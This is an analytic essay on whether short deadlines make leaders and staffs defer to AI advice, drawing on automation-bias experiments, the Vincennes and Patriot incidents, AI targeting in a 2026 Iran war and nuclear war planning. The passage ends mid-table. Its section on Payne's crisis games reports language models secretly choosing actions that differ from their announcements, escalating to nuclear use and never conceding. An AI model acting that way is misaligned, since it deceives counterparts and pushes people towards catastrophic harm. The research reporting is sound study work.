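The studies disagree partly because getting the advice took more effort in one than in the other. Swaroop and colleagues put the AI's recommendation and a one-line reason in a red box beside the puzzle, so accepting it took almost no time. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chatbot and ask. Hurried people would accept the recommendation in the red box and might well avoid the chatbot. The same should be true of leaders. A one-line recommendation at the top of a briefing is easier to take in than a ten-page comparison of options, so a short deadline would make the recommendation more influential and might leave the comparison unread.

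The results also depend on how much people rely on the machine when they are not in a hurry. Without a deadline, people in the puzzle experiments who had opened the chatbot followed about three-quarters of its wrong answers, whereas Swaroop's volunteers followed 41 per cent. The higher rate had less room to rise, although it was still well below 100 per cent. Shaw and Nave also calculated their rate only for puzzles on which people had chosen to ask the chatbot, and people who choose to ask are probably inclined to accept the answer.

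Reliability matters because hurried people still have some idea of how good the machine is. Boussemart's team told participants that the computer's plans were not the best possible, and some refused to use them because they thought they could do better by hand. In Rice's experiment, people relied more on the aid under time pressure, but whether this helped or harmed them depended on how often the aid was right. The same reliance under time pressure can therefore look harmless in an experiment with an excellent system and look like automation bias in one with a poor system.

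Some experiments compared a group that had a deadline with a group that did not, while others tested the same people both ways. Swaroop and colleagues used both designs with the same puzzles and found a clear effect with one and an uncertain effect with the other. Several other experiments, including Rosbach's and Rieger and Manzey's, tested the same people both ways. If their participants also kept hurrying when they no longer had a deadline, those studies would understate the effect of haste.

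### The effect that survives

Haste weakens people's checking and unaided judgement more consistently than it increases their agreement with a machine. Unaided performance got worse in the experiments on aliens, puzzles, luggage, hidden letters and tumour cells, though only slightly for tumour cells. Agreement rose among the drone operators in Rice's study, slightly among the pathologists, and clearly among participants in the alien experiment who saw the recommendation first. Agreement with wrong answers stayed level in the puzzle study, and agreement fell among Cao's participants when they had less time to weigh the suggestion.

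Time pressure does not always harm unaided judgement either. In Swaroop's first experiment, people without AI did no worse with the timers than without them, perhaps because they hurried in both cases. The evidence on checking comes from fewer studies, mainly those by Tatasciore and Loft and by Rieger and Manzey. The programmers' greater use of unchanged AI output is consistent with this evidence, but Padmakumar and colleagues did not establish whether that output was wrong.

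This pattern gives a staff reason to worry even when a leader overrules a system's recommendation with three minutes left. The leader's alternative was also chosen in haste and may be worse than the recommendation, though the overruling may reassure an observer that the leader is still in charge. In the puzzle study, people with 30 seconds and no chatbot were wrong two times in three. A leader who agrees with the system no more often than usual may also have stopped noticing which recommendations deserve agreement.

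The experiments suggest that time pressure is most likely to increase a leader's deference to an AI in a crisis if the recommendation arrives before the leader has formed a view, takes seconds to read, and concerns a problem that would take far longer to work out independently. Deference is less likely to increase if the leader already has a preference and has to spend scarce time studying the AI's case against it. In both situations, the leader will probably be worse at telling good advice from bad, but how much worse is unknown for decisions that take hours instead of seconds.

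## Judging whether officers and leaders would do the same

Most of the people in those experiments worked alone, had seconds or minutes to answer, and lost little if they were wrong. Heads of government have advisers, usually have hours or days to decide, and can lose a war or an election by choosing badly. Any of these differences could make them defer to a machine either less or more than the volunteers did.

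Extra time helps only if it is enough to check the advice. The puzzles Shaw and Nave used take about a minute to check. A president cannot establish in a week whether a rival would back down after an air strike, so a leader with three days may be as short of time, relative to the problem, as a volunteer with thirty seconds. Advisers can help check the advice, but they may defer to the AI too. Leaders also have political reasons both to follow the advice and to resist it, since they will have to explain themselves if they overrule a system that turns out to be right or if they start a war on a computer's advice.

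### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

The closest comparison of future officers with civilians uses a task from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at the wings and tail of a military aircraft in a picture to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

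In the first five rounds, participants had 10 seconds and could see most of the aircraft. In the last five, they had 7 seconds, and the picture completely hid one of the identifying features. They changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in these harder rounds. Haste may have contributed, but the pictures also got worse when the time limit shortened, and by then participants may have been tired or bored.

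People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures include switches to both right and wrong answers. If the pattern holds for leaders, one who has recently started using AI would be more suggestible than one who has never used it. But Horowitz and Kahn point out that fairly junior personnel, not White House officials, would do this task.

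In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed it for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted mistakes only in the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

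| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all counted trials) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of trials with wrong advice, adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice (share of all counted trials) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first row understates the problem because the advice was wrong in only about half the trials. The second row corrects for this and adjusts for differences in AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the civilians.

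The last row probably exaggerates how much people distrusted good advice. If half the recommendations were correct, the row would mean that both groups rejected about nine in ten of the correct ones. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only advice that contradicted a person's first answer. But 702 civilians who each played five easier rounds, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine, would produce about 1,560 trials, and the study reports 1,592. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. Someone who was already right and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The same problem would make the rates for wrong advice too low, because someone who was already wrong could agree with the AI without switching.

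Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' better judgement, but say they cannot prove it. Selection could also explain it, because young people who apply to a military academy and get in differ from other students in many ways. The civilians also took the survey three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI. The training explanation does fit the finding that cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told the adviser was extensively tested as when told it was still in training, while civilians changed theirs almost equally often in both cases.

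The experiment can't show whether haste makes officers defer, because the count left out the 7-second rounds. Everyone also answered before seeing the advice, the order that protected people best in earlier experiments. The cadets were about 23 years old, and generals have decades more experience, though little of it may be with AI.

### Professionals in simulated crises

Professionals have sometimes reacted to AI by slowing down. Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals. Some had no AI, some had it as a decision aid, and some faced a crisis in which it had authority to decide. According to the VCU Wilder School, when the AI was in charge, participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in crises without AI.

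This result counts against the idea that professionals simply defer to a machine, since asking for more intelligence is not deferring. But Whyte varied the AI's role and did not vary the deadline. If a president has only six minutes and spends them asking for more intelligence, the AI's recommendation may still be all there is to go on when time runs out.

In another simulation, almost 700 emergency-management and homeland-security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia responded to a foreign government's interference in an election. The AI belonged to the attacker. The VCU Wilder School reports that when an AI program ran the whole attack, most participants again hesitated and asked for more intelligence. A small group, who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession, took risks and acted against their training. Experience and education moderated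 people's reactions when AI assisted human hackers, but made no difference when AI was in charge. People may react differently to an AI adviser than to an AI attacker, but the result is a reason not to assume that experienced officials will keep their habits when the technology is new to them.

Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, describes an experiment closer to the worry about leaders. Tao put 113 people, most of whom reported no relevant expertise, in a position like Stanislav Petrov's in 1983. They judged five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to launch first. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

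Two of the three groups also saw what they believed was an AI system's assessment. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 per cent launched the strike, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI make a glaring mistake in an earlier crisis.

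With 113 participants, these percentages represent 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44, so the result depends on about eight extra launches. Everyone also had the same time limit, so the experiment suggests that people defer to a trusted system when they have less than two minutes, but does not show whether they would have deferred just as much with an hour. No group received the same assessment from a human expert, and Tao acknowledges that such an expert might have swayed people equally.

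Tao suggests that real leaders might do better because they might try harder when the stakes are real and may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. They might do worse because a real system might draw on thousands of indicators that nobody could read in time, and because its users might have had months or years of good experience with it instead of four rounds. Long experience with the system is probably more common among staffs than leaders. A president may see a warning system at work a few times in a term, while the officers who run it see it perform well in one exercise after another.

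### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

Military accidents show what trained people do when the danger is real. The USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988 when it shot down the Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), contradicts this. Aegis provided accurate tracking data but could not identify an aircraft's type, so people had to interpret the data.

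The crew made two serious errors. First, an operator picked up a signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and attributed it to the airliner. The operator had left the receiver set to the area around the airfield, so the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never linked the signal to the airliner. Second, in the last half-minute or so before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending. The ship's recordings show that the aircraft climbed the whole way. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached only as it fell after the missiles had hit it.

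The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and the gunboats took up much of his attention. He relied on his air-defence adviser, who relied on the petty officer. The adviser's own console could show the true altitude, but he did not look at it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the men who had given him the reports.

Checking would have taken only a glance, so a shortage of time can't fully explain why the adviser didn't do it. He seems not to have thought he needed to. Navy medical specialists suggested that members of the crew had unconsciously made the data fit the attack they were expecting, which the inquiry calls "scenario fulfillment". People in a crisis might therefore make decisions without checking them, even when they still have enough time to check.

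Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. The admiral who led the inquiry thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General Crist, the regional commander, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that, because the aircraft was still approaching and had answered no warnings. All three were judging their own service or command, but the recorded altitudes do not depend on their opinions. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, though it was not heading for his ship.

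During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US crews made roughly the opposite mistake. The Patriot air-defence system classified two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, as enemy missiles, and its batteries shot both down, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with the system's error and continued because units relied by default on its automatic settings. A psychologist who worked on Patriot, writing for the research group CNAS (2017), calls it one of the first US tactical systems that could use lethal force with little direct human oversight.

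The Army knew that Patriot was poor at identifying aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing that said earlier exercises and tests had revealed this and urged crews to operate Patriot manually. Commanders were therefore partly responsible for the crews' trust in the classifications. The crews also had little to check a classification against, since some batteries had weak communication links even to their own headquarters.

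Haste mattered here too. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) put the flight time of the Iraqi missiles at between three and seven minutes, depending on the type. The slides also compare the costs of the two possible errors. A missile that got through could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the numbers were 1,000 and 10, a crew that had to choose immediately would minimise expected deaths by firing whenever the chance of a real missile was above about 1 per cent:

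*p* × 1,000 > (1 − *p*) × 10, so *p* > 0.0099

Nine of the eleven engagements that US Patriot units fought during the invasion were against real missiles, so a crew that followed the system could be acting sensibly on average and still kill pilots on its own side. This calculation leaves out the option of waiting or asking headquarters, which the crews most needed. It also does not apply to a president facing a nuclear alarm, for whom a mistaken launch could be far worse than a delayed one.

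In both cases, the crews needed to compare what they had heard with another source of information. A general instruction to trust the machine more, or less, would not have worked for both, because the *Vincennes* crew would have done better to believe the system's data and the Patriot crews to doubt the system's conclusions.

### AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best evidence so far of how AI affects the pace of military operations. According to Kahn and colleagues, about twenty people using the Maven system had already matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than two thousand support staff in 2003. In the Iran war, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. Newsweek reported that it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets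 in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average.

People may have had more than 86 seconds to judge each target, because teams work in parallel and staffs prepare many targets before a war starts. Similarly, early reports about Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to suggest people as targets, said that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think that this is probably wrong and that the strikes reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, senior officers had decided this in advance, and giving operators more time would have changed little. The drop in staff numbers may be more dangerous than the pace, because fewer people see each target and have a chance to notice a mistake.

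On the first day of the war, missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that more than 120 children died and that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. US investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By late November, the Pentagon had not published the results.

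Most public information about AI's role comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which drew on officials involved in the unpublished review. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists the four causes that Bloomberg reported: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline goes further than this list by blaming only AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

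David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, the officer may have approved the target without judging it. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. To find out whether anybody deferred to Maven, investigators would have to establish what the approving officers saw, how long they had, and whether they knew how old the images were.

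It is also unclear whether haste caused the mistake. If the target file was out of date, an officer with a whole day to read it could have approved the same strike. Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to get a new image or ask how old the existing one was. US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software might well spot an outdated image faster than an analyst, provided it does not rely on the same outdated records.

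The Minab strike is evidence about analysts and commanders more than about heads of government. A president who orders a campaign of thousands of strikes cannot weigh each one, with or without AI. Political leaders decide whether to go to war, how fast to fight and how many people check targets. Those choices may have made the mistake more likely, but none of these accounts describes a leader making them on an AI system's recommendation.

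### Which claims reach the leader

The argument that short decision times lead leaders to defer to AI advice depends on five linked claims. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and most of it comes from people who rank below leaders.

| Claim | Officers and staffs | Heads of government |
|---|---|---|
| Tempo rises | Supported for targeting, with Maven | Not shown |
| Deliberation time shrinks | Plausible, but the Iran reports do not time individual decisions | Very short in some nuclear attacks, because of missile flight times and not AI |
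| No independent view | The *Vincennes* crew held too firm a view | Kennedy had a clear preference on the first day in 1962 |
| Checking costs more than accepting | True of the Patriot crews, false of the altitude on the *Vincennes* | Likely in a nuclear attack, but not observed with AI advice |
| The recommendation becomes the decision | Happened with Patriot and sometimes among cadets | No direct evidence in these studies and cases |

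The claim that leaders have no view of their own looks weakest, since politicians usually come to a crisis with opinions about the opponent. But they may have no view on technical questions, such as whether a radar track is real, and an AI system's assessment could be decisive on those.

Some writers infer how leaders would behave from evidence about staffs, because there is little evidence about leaders themselves. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that decision support systems could push nuclear decision-makers towards escalation, drawing on theories of decision-making and the reported use of AI to select targets in Gaza and Ukraine. The mechanism is plausible, but choosing a target within a war is very different from choosing whether to start a nuclear war. The gaps in the evidence don't show that leaders resist AI advice, either. Whyte (2023), in *Learning to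 trust Skynet*, noted that little was known about how elite decision-makers would perceive algorithmic analyses and decisions.

A government can protect the steps below the leader, where the documented failures happened, without waiting for that evidence. The captain of the *Vincennes* held his fire at first, although his adviser wanted to engage sooner, and weighed the reports he received. But some of the most important reports were false, and thinking about them longer would not have corrected them.

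## Preparing options in advance: what nuclear war plans teach

A government that expects to be short of time in a crisis can prepare *precomputed options*, which are courses of action that planners work out beforehand so that the leader only has to select one. Armies relied on such options long before computers. Their history matters for AI advice because a president who picks from a list, whether a staff wrote it years ago or software wrote it a minute ago, faces the question of how much of the decision is still theirs.

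### The German army on 1 August 1914

In 1914 the German army planned to march through Belgium and Luxembourg and defeat France before Russia could fully mobilise. The General Staff had spent years fitting the plan to railway timetables. A declaration of war on Russia would therefore send most of the army west, against France.

Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August 1914. Late that afternoon, Kaiser Wilhelm believed that Britain had offered to guarantee French neutrality if Germany left France alone. He told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to march the whole army east instead. The Spectator's *General von Moltke's Memoirs* (1923) reports that Moltke said nobody could suddenly turn a million men around, and that the Kaiser would get only "a mere mass of armed men, without organization and without commissariat". The Kaiser retorted that Moltke's uncle, a famous field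 marshal, would have given a different answer. He overruled Moltke and ordered the army to stay out of Luxembourg. At eleven that night, a telegram from the British king showed that the German ambassador had misunderstood a hypothetical question and that Britain had made no such offer. The Kaiser told Moltke to do what he liked, and the advance west went ahead.

Moltke wrote this account in November 1914, after losing his command, so he had reason to stress that the order was impossible. HistoryNet objects that he never told the Kaiser about a carefully prepared plan for an attack in the east, or about yearly exercises in rerouting trains. But his own General Staff had scrapped its eastern deployment plan in April 1913, sixteen months before the order, and kept only one plan ready, so Moltke was probably right that the army could not turn round that night. The Kaiser's order suggests that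 he did not realise the eastern plan was gone.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the outcome "war by timetable". If he was right, the planners had in effect decided on war before the crisis began. Marc Trachtenberg doubts this in *New Light on 1914* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). Russian ministers knew the risk when they chose on 24 and 25 July to begin secret preparations for mobilisation. German leaders put off compromise because they thought Russia was bluffing. The military preparations also created the fear of war that finally made governments want to negotiate. At 3 a.m. on 30 July, after news of a partial Russian mobilisation, the German chancellor demanded that Austria accept a negotiated solution. Trachtenberg still accepts that Russia's general mobilisation later that day cut the diplomacy short. Dale Copeland, replying to him, thinks the order of the mobilisations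 hardly matters, because Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia.

On either view, political leaders chose to risk war, but the timetables limited which war they could fight and how long they could wait. The German plan worked only if Germany mobilised faster than Russia, so each day of Russian preparation made waiting look more dangerous. Moltke was responsible for the plan and also urged the government to use it. In *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (1914), a memorandum to the chancellor dated 29 July, he pressed for mobilisation and treated a two-front war as inevitable. According to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, chiefs of the General Staff had repeatedly exceeded their powers in this way, although the chancellor had the upper hand in decisions about armaments.

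The timetables were also less fixed than Moltke made them sound. *War Planning* describes the planning of the period as continuous and often murky, with anxious officials sometimes improvising major changes at the last minute. A general who says a plan can't be changed may only mean that no one has prepared for changes.

### The first American nuclear war plan

By the late 1950s, several American commanders had their own plans for nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union and its allies. The plans often covered the same targets, and the commanders' aircraft could have interfered with one another. In 1960 a joint staff in Nebraska combined these plans into the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. General Thomas Power directed this staff and led the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the air force's long-range bombers and missiles. The first version, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961.

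The planners started with more than 80,000 potential targets and reduced them to 3,729 installations. Because one weapon could destroy several neighbouring installations, these needed only 1,060 aim points. The planners then assigned weapons to each aim point until they were confident enough that at least one would get through. If each weapon arrives with probability *p* and the weapons fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* arrives is

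1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

President Eisenhower had approved a minimum 75 per cent chance of at least one weapon reaching its target, but the plan averaged 85 per cent. If each weapon had an even chance of arriving, for example, two would meet the minimum, but reaching 85 per cent would take three. This seemingly technical difference would increase the number of weapons by half, and a president would be unlikely to think to ask about it with missiles already in flight.

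President Kennedy was briefed on the result on 13 September 1961. The text of the briefing survives as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). The forces on alert could immediately launch 1,004 aircraft and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons. With at least 14 hours to prepare, the United States could launch 2,244 carrying 3,267 weapons, or about three weapons for every aim point.

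The plan had 14 "options", which differed almost entirely in how long the forces had been getting ready. Option 7, for instance, covered what the United States could launch after six hours of preparation. The options were based on how much a president could fire rather than on what he might want to attack. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr 2007) gives 16 options and a longest preparation time of 28 hours, perhaps because the planners later revised the plan.

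Kennedy could vary the plan in some ways. He could use it to retaliate or to strike first, and he could spare most targets in the Soviet Union's satellite states. He could also, in principle, order the forces not to attack cities directly. But the briefers told him that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole" and that carrying out only part of it would be gravely risky. Bombers in later waves relied on earlier weapons to destroy the air defences in their path, and forces he held back might not survive to be used later. Once he had given the order, nobody could quickly rework the plan for different circumstances.

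The briefers also argued that sparing cities would achieve little. About 800 of the aim points were military, many of them near cities, so fallout would still cause many millions of casualties. They doubted that Soviet leaders would notice the restraint. They warned against adding too many options, because a country under attack would need a simple response.

Some of these obstacles were real. But the organisation that had approved the plan was also the one warning Kennedy about the dangers of departing from it, and he had no competing plan to compare it with. Carl Kaysen, on the National Security Council staff, had tried to supply one the week before. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) describes his proposal to plan for a much smaller first strike, aimed at the Soviet Union's few long-range missiles, in case the crisis over Berlin turned violent.

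Six days after the briefing, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, received a list of questions reflecting Kennedy's and McNamara's concerns. Could an attack leave out cities, centres of government, China or Eastern Europe? Was a limited first strike feasible? Did the plan destroy the same targets more than once? What if the alarm was false? Kennedy wanted different options during a crisis, but Lemnitzer replied in October that SIOP-62 was "far better than anything previously in existence" and promised that the following year's version would be more flexible. In Burr's judgement, this left Kennedy with no military alternative to a massive attack. Kaysen had proposed a surprise attack on a nuclear power, so it may be fortunate that the military did not take up his idea.

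### Why more options did not always mean more choice

The next version, SIOP-63, took effect on 1 August 1962 and was in force during the Cuban missile crisis. The Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) describes how the Joint Chiefs, under pressure from McNamara, divided the targets into three groups and asked for five options.

| Option | When | Nuclear forces | Other military targets outside cities | Military, industrial and government targets in cities |
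|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | First strike | Attack | Hold back | Hold back |
| II | First strike | Attack | Attack | Hold back |
| III | After warning of an attack | Attack | Hold back | Hold back |
| IV | After warning of an attack | Attack | Attack | Hold back |
| V | After warning of an attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |

A president could also spare individual countries or use only some of the forces. Together these variations allowed as many as 4,000 courses of action. Each independent yes-or-no choice doubles the total, so five options with ten such choices would give 5,120.

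A president with 15 minutes to choose among the 4,000 options would have less than a quarter of a second for each, so someone else would have to narrow them down. That person would have more influence over the decision than one would expect from such a long list.

The five options were not equally usable, either. The Joint Chiefs told the planners to favour option V, the largest, if demands on the forces conflicted. They gave option III the last claim on forces, and Lemnitzer doubted that anyone would ever use it. A selective attack also required central control, but the communications were so vulnerable that Vice Admiral Parker, the planning staff's former deputy director, doubted they would work in a nuclear war. He preferred to trust field commanders to do their best with what they had. The president's choice could therefore have failed to reach the bombers.

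The options reached Kennedy slowly and with gaps. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, his naval aide recorded in August 1962 that Kennedy could not carry out the plan without consulting the Defense Department, and that the president's emergency briefcase therefore lacked certain information. The published text does not specify what was missing. After Kennedy was briefed on the new plan on 14 September, Lemnitzer suggested keeping the briefing book in the Joint Chiefs' war room, where officers could update it. He assured Kennedy that it could reach the White House in a few minutes, but in a surprise attack those minutes might have been a large share of the time Kennedy had.

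McNamara had meanwhile asked for tables showing the weapons, damage, surviving Soviet forces and casualties for each option. He wanted them by 1 October, two months after the plan took effect and two weeks after Kennedy's briefing. So Kennedy may have learned what the options were before anyone had finished estimating the deaths under each.

On 14 November 1962, less than three weeks after Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba, the Joint Chiefs told McNamara that the next version of the nuclear war plan needed only minor changes. Burr writes that the plan would still cause the huge scale of destruction that had worried McNamara. Richard Nixon, who took office in 1969, was the first president to ask the Pentagon directly for limited nuclear options, but they became available only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, after he had left office.

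People disagree about whether presidents should want such options. The option of a small strike gives a leader an alternative to destroying whole countries, but it may make using nuclear weapons seem manageable. Adding choices helps only if they include the ones a sensible leader would want. In October 1962, Kennedy chose a blockade, which was not on the list of nuclear options.

### How planners come to share the decision

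Preparing options in advance moves judgement from the crisis to the planning stage. By the time a leader sees the list, planners have already decided what counts as a target, how certain its destruction must be and how capable the enemy is. These choices can be hard to detect afterwards, and the result would look to a president like a military requirement. The Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific complained that SIOP-62 counted the damage from blast but left out fire and radiation. Leaving out those effects makes more weapons seem necessary. The Pacific commander's representative said that the planners also assumed every advantage for the enemy and played down American capabilities.

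Outsiders had little chance to question these assumptions. In August 1961 the Navy shared the results of its own simulation of the plan, in which civilian organisations had taken part. Power complained that this might have exposed secrets, though the Navy was confident it had not. He stopped his staff's hand-played war games and had the information from them destroyed. The Joint Chiefs later barred civilian contractors from war games of current plans. Secrecy was a legitimate concern, and the Navy had an interest in criticising the plan because it competed with the Strategic Air Command for money and missions. But under the rule, the military organisations that had written the plan or would carry it out were left to do most of the testing.

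How options are listed also frames the choice. A president who sees five sizes of attack is likely to focus on how large the attack should be and think less about whether to attack. In the missile crisis, McNamara added the blockade to the options only on the first evening, so Kennedy might never have heard of it if he'd had to choose from a printed list in fifteen minutes.

Leaders are also unlikely to know the list of options well. According to surviving documents, Kennedy was briefed on the plans in September 1961 and September 1962, and perhaps once in between. Practising the choice would mean facing an ambiguous warning, picking an option and finding out what it leads to, which a leader doesn't do by listening to a briefing. A leader who has never practised has to rely on whoever is explaining the options.

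The case for preparing options early is still strong. In peacetime, planners can spend months on a question and consult lawyers, diplomats and allies, who may be unreachable in the middle of the night. A leader who has worked through the options beforehand can choose quickly without deferring to anyone. In 1914 and 1961, leaders mostly had not worked through the options their planners had prepared.

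### Options that an AI system writes during a crisis

An AI system could remove one weakness of the old plans, the lack of alternatives at short notice. The briefers told Kennedy that nobody could rework the plan quickly, and the Kaiser discovered that his staff had dropped the alternative he wanted. A language model can draft new options within seconds and adapt them to what has just happened. It can also suggest an option nobody in the room has mentioned, and could have added a blockade to Kennedy's list early in the Cuban missile crisis.

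But describing an operation does not make it ready to carry out. For SIOP-63, planners spent months working out a route past enemy defences for each of about 1,700 aircraft, checking each one's chances of reaching its target, and adjusting the timing so that American weapons did not destroy American planes. Software can speed up such calculations, but a fluent paragraph proposing "a limited strike on the airfield" does not show that anyone has done them. Moltke's objection about a mass of armed men without supplies would apply to many plans that read well.

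These options are attractive because they can be produced quickly, but that speed leaves no time to check them against the law, the allies' likely reaction or the state of the forces. Their assumptions are also harder to trace. A critic of SIOP-62 could find out who had approved the 75 per cent minimum. If a language model's option depends on an opponent backing down, that assumption may come from the model's training, the wording of the request or an outdated report, and possibly no person chose it. Asking a second model is a weaker check than asking a second expert with different experience, because the two models were probably trained on much of the same text.

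A staff can get some of the benefits of both methods by having the AI system modify options that people have already reviewed. The system would list every change, and officers would confirm which changes the forces could carry out. The leader and advisers could then spend their few minutes on those changes. If no reviewed option is close enough to modify, the staff should tell the leader plainly that nobody has examined the system's proposal.

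### Language models in nuclear crisis games

Researchers have begun to study what language models choose in such crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

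Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area, were used in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes, which are aimed at targets such as major cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a random "accident" built into the game escalated it. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

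The 95 per cent figure probably overstates how often the models decided to use nuclear weapons. It includes every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are only threats. Payne notes three cases in which a model made such a threat before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold. Accidents, which happened in 86 per cent of games, could also raise an action to that level.

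The rules rewarded escalation as well. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and the bigger the difference, the more it gained. Threats of strategic strikes had their full effect only after one side had reached the level of nuclear use. The models' inputs did not include the numerical value of each action, but they did show which side was winning. Under one scenario's instructions, the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. A human player who wanted to win might also have learned to escalate and avoid concessions.

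Deadlines seemed to change the models' behaviour, especially GPT-5.2's. In games without a stated deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time. When the game ended after 12 to 20 turns and the side with more territory won, it did so every time. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including the one about annihilation, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story. The deadlines also limited the number of turns rather than the time the models had to think, so the games are evidence of how a model reacts to looming defeat, but not of how it acts in haste.

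The games also don't show how AI advice affects people. No people took part, and the models played leaders, including one described in the instructions as unpredictable and fond of risk. A model preparing balanced options for a president might behave differently, and the president might reject its proposals. Payne cites an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That gives some reason to worry about the advice, but not about whether leaders would take it. The three models in the games are also out of date, as Payne expected they soon would be. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) continues this work by testing models on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation.

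The most useful finding for staff who use AI to write options is that how they describe a crisis may strongly affect the options they get. If an aide types "we must respond by midnight" when the deadline is self-imposed, the system may propose harsher measures. Staff can check for this by submitting the same facts with and without the deadline and comparing the results.

### Reviewing options in peacetime

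The failures of 1914 and the early 1960s suggest a procedure for reviewing any option before a crisis, whether people or software drafted it. A staff could keep one page for each option. For the convoy that would reach a port at six o'clock, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry for "stop the convoy at sea" |
|---|---|
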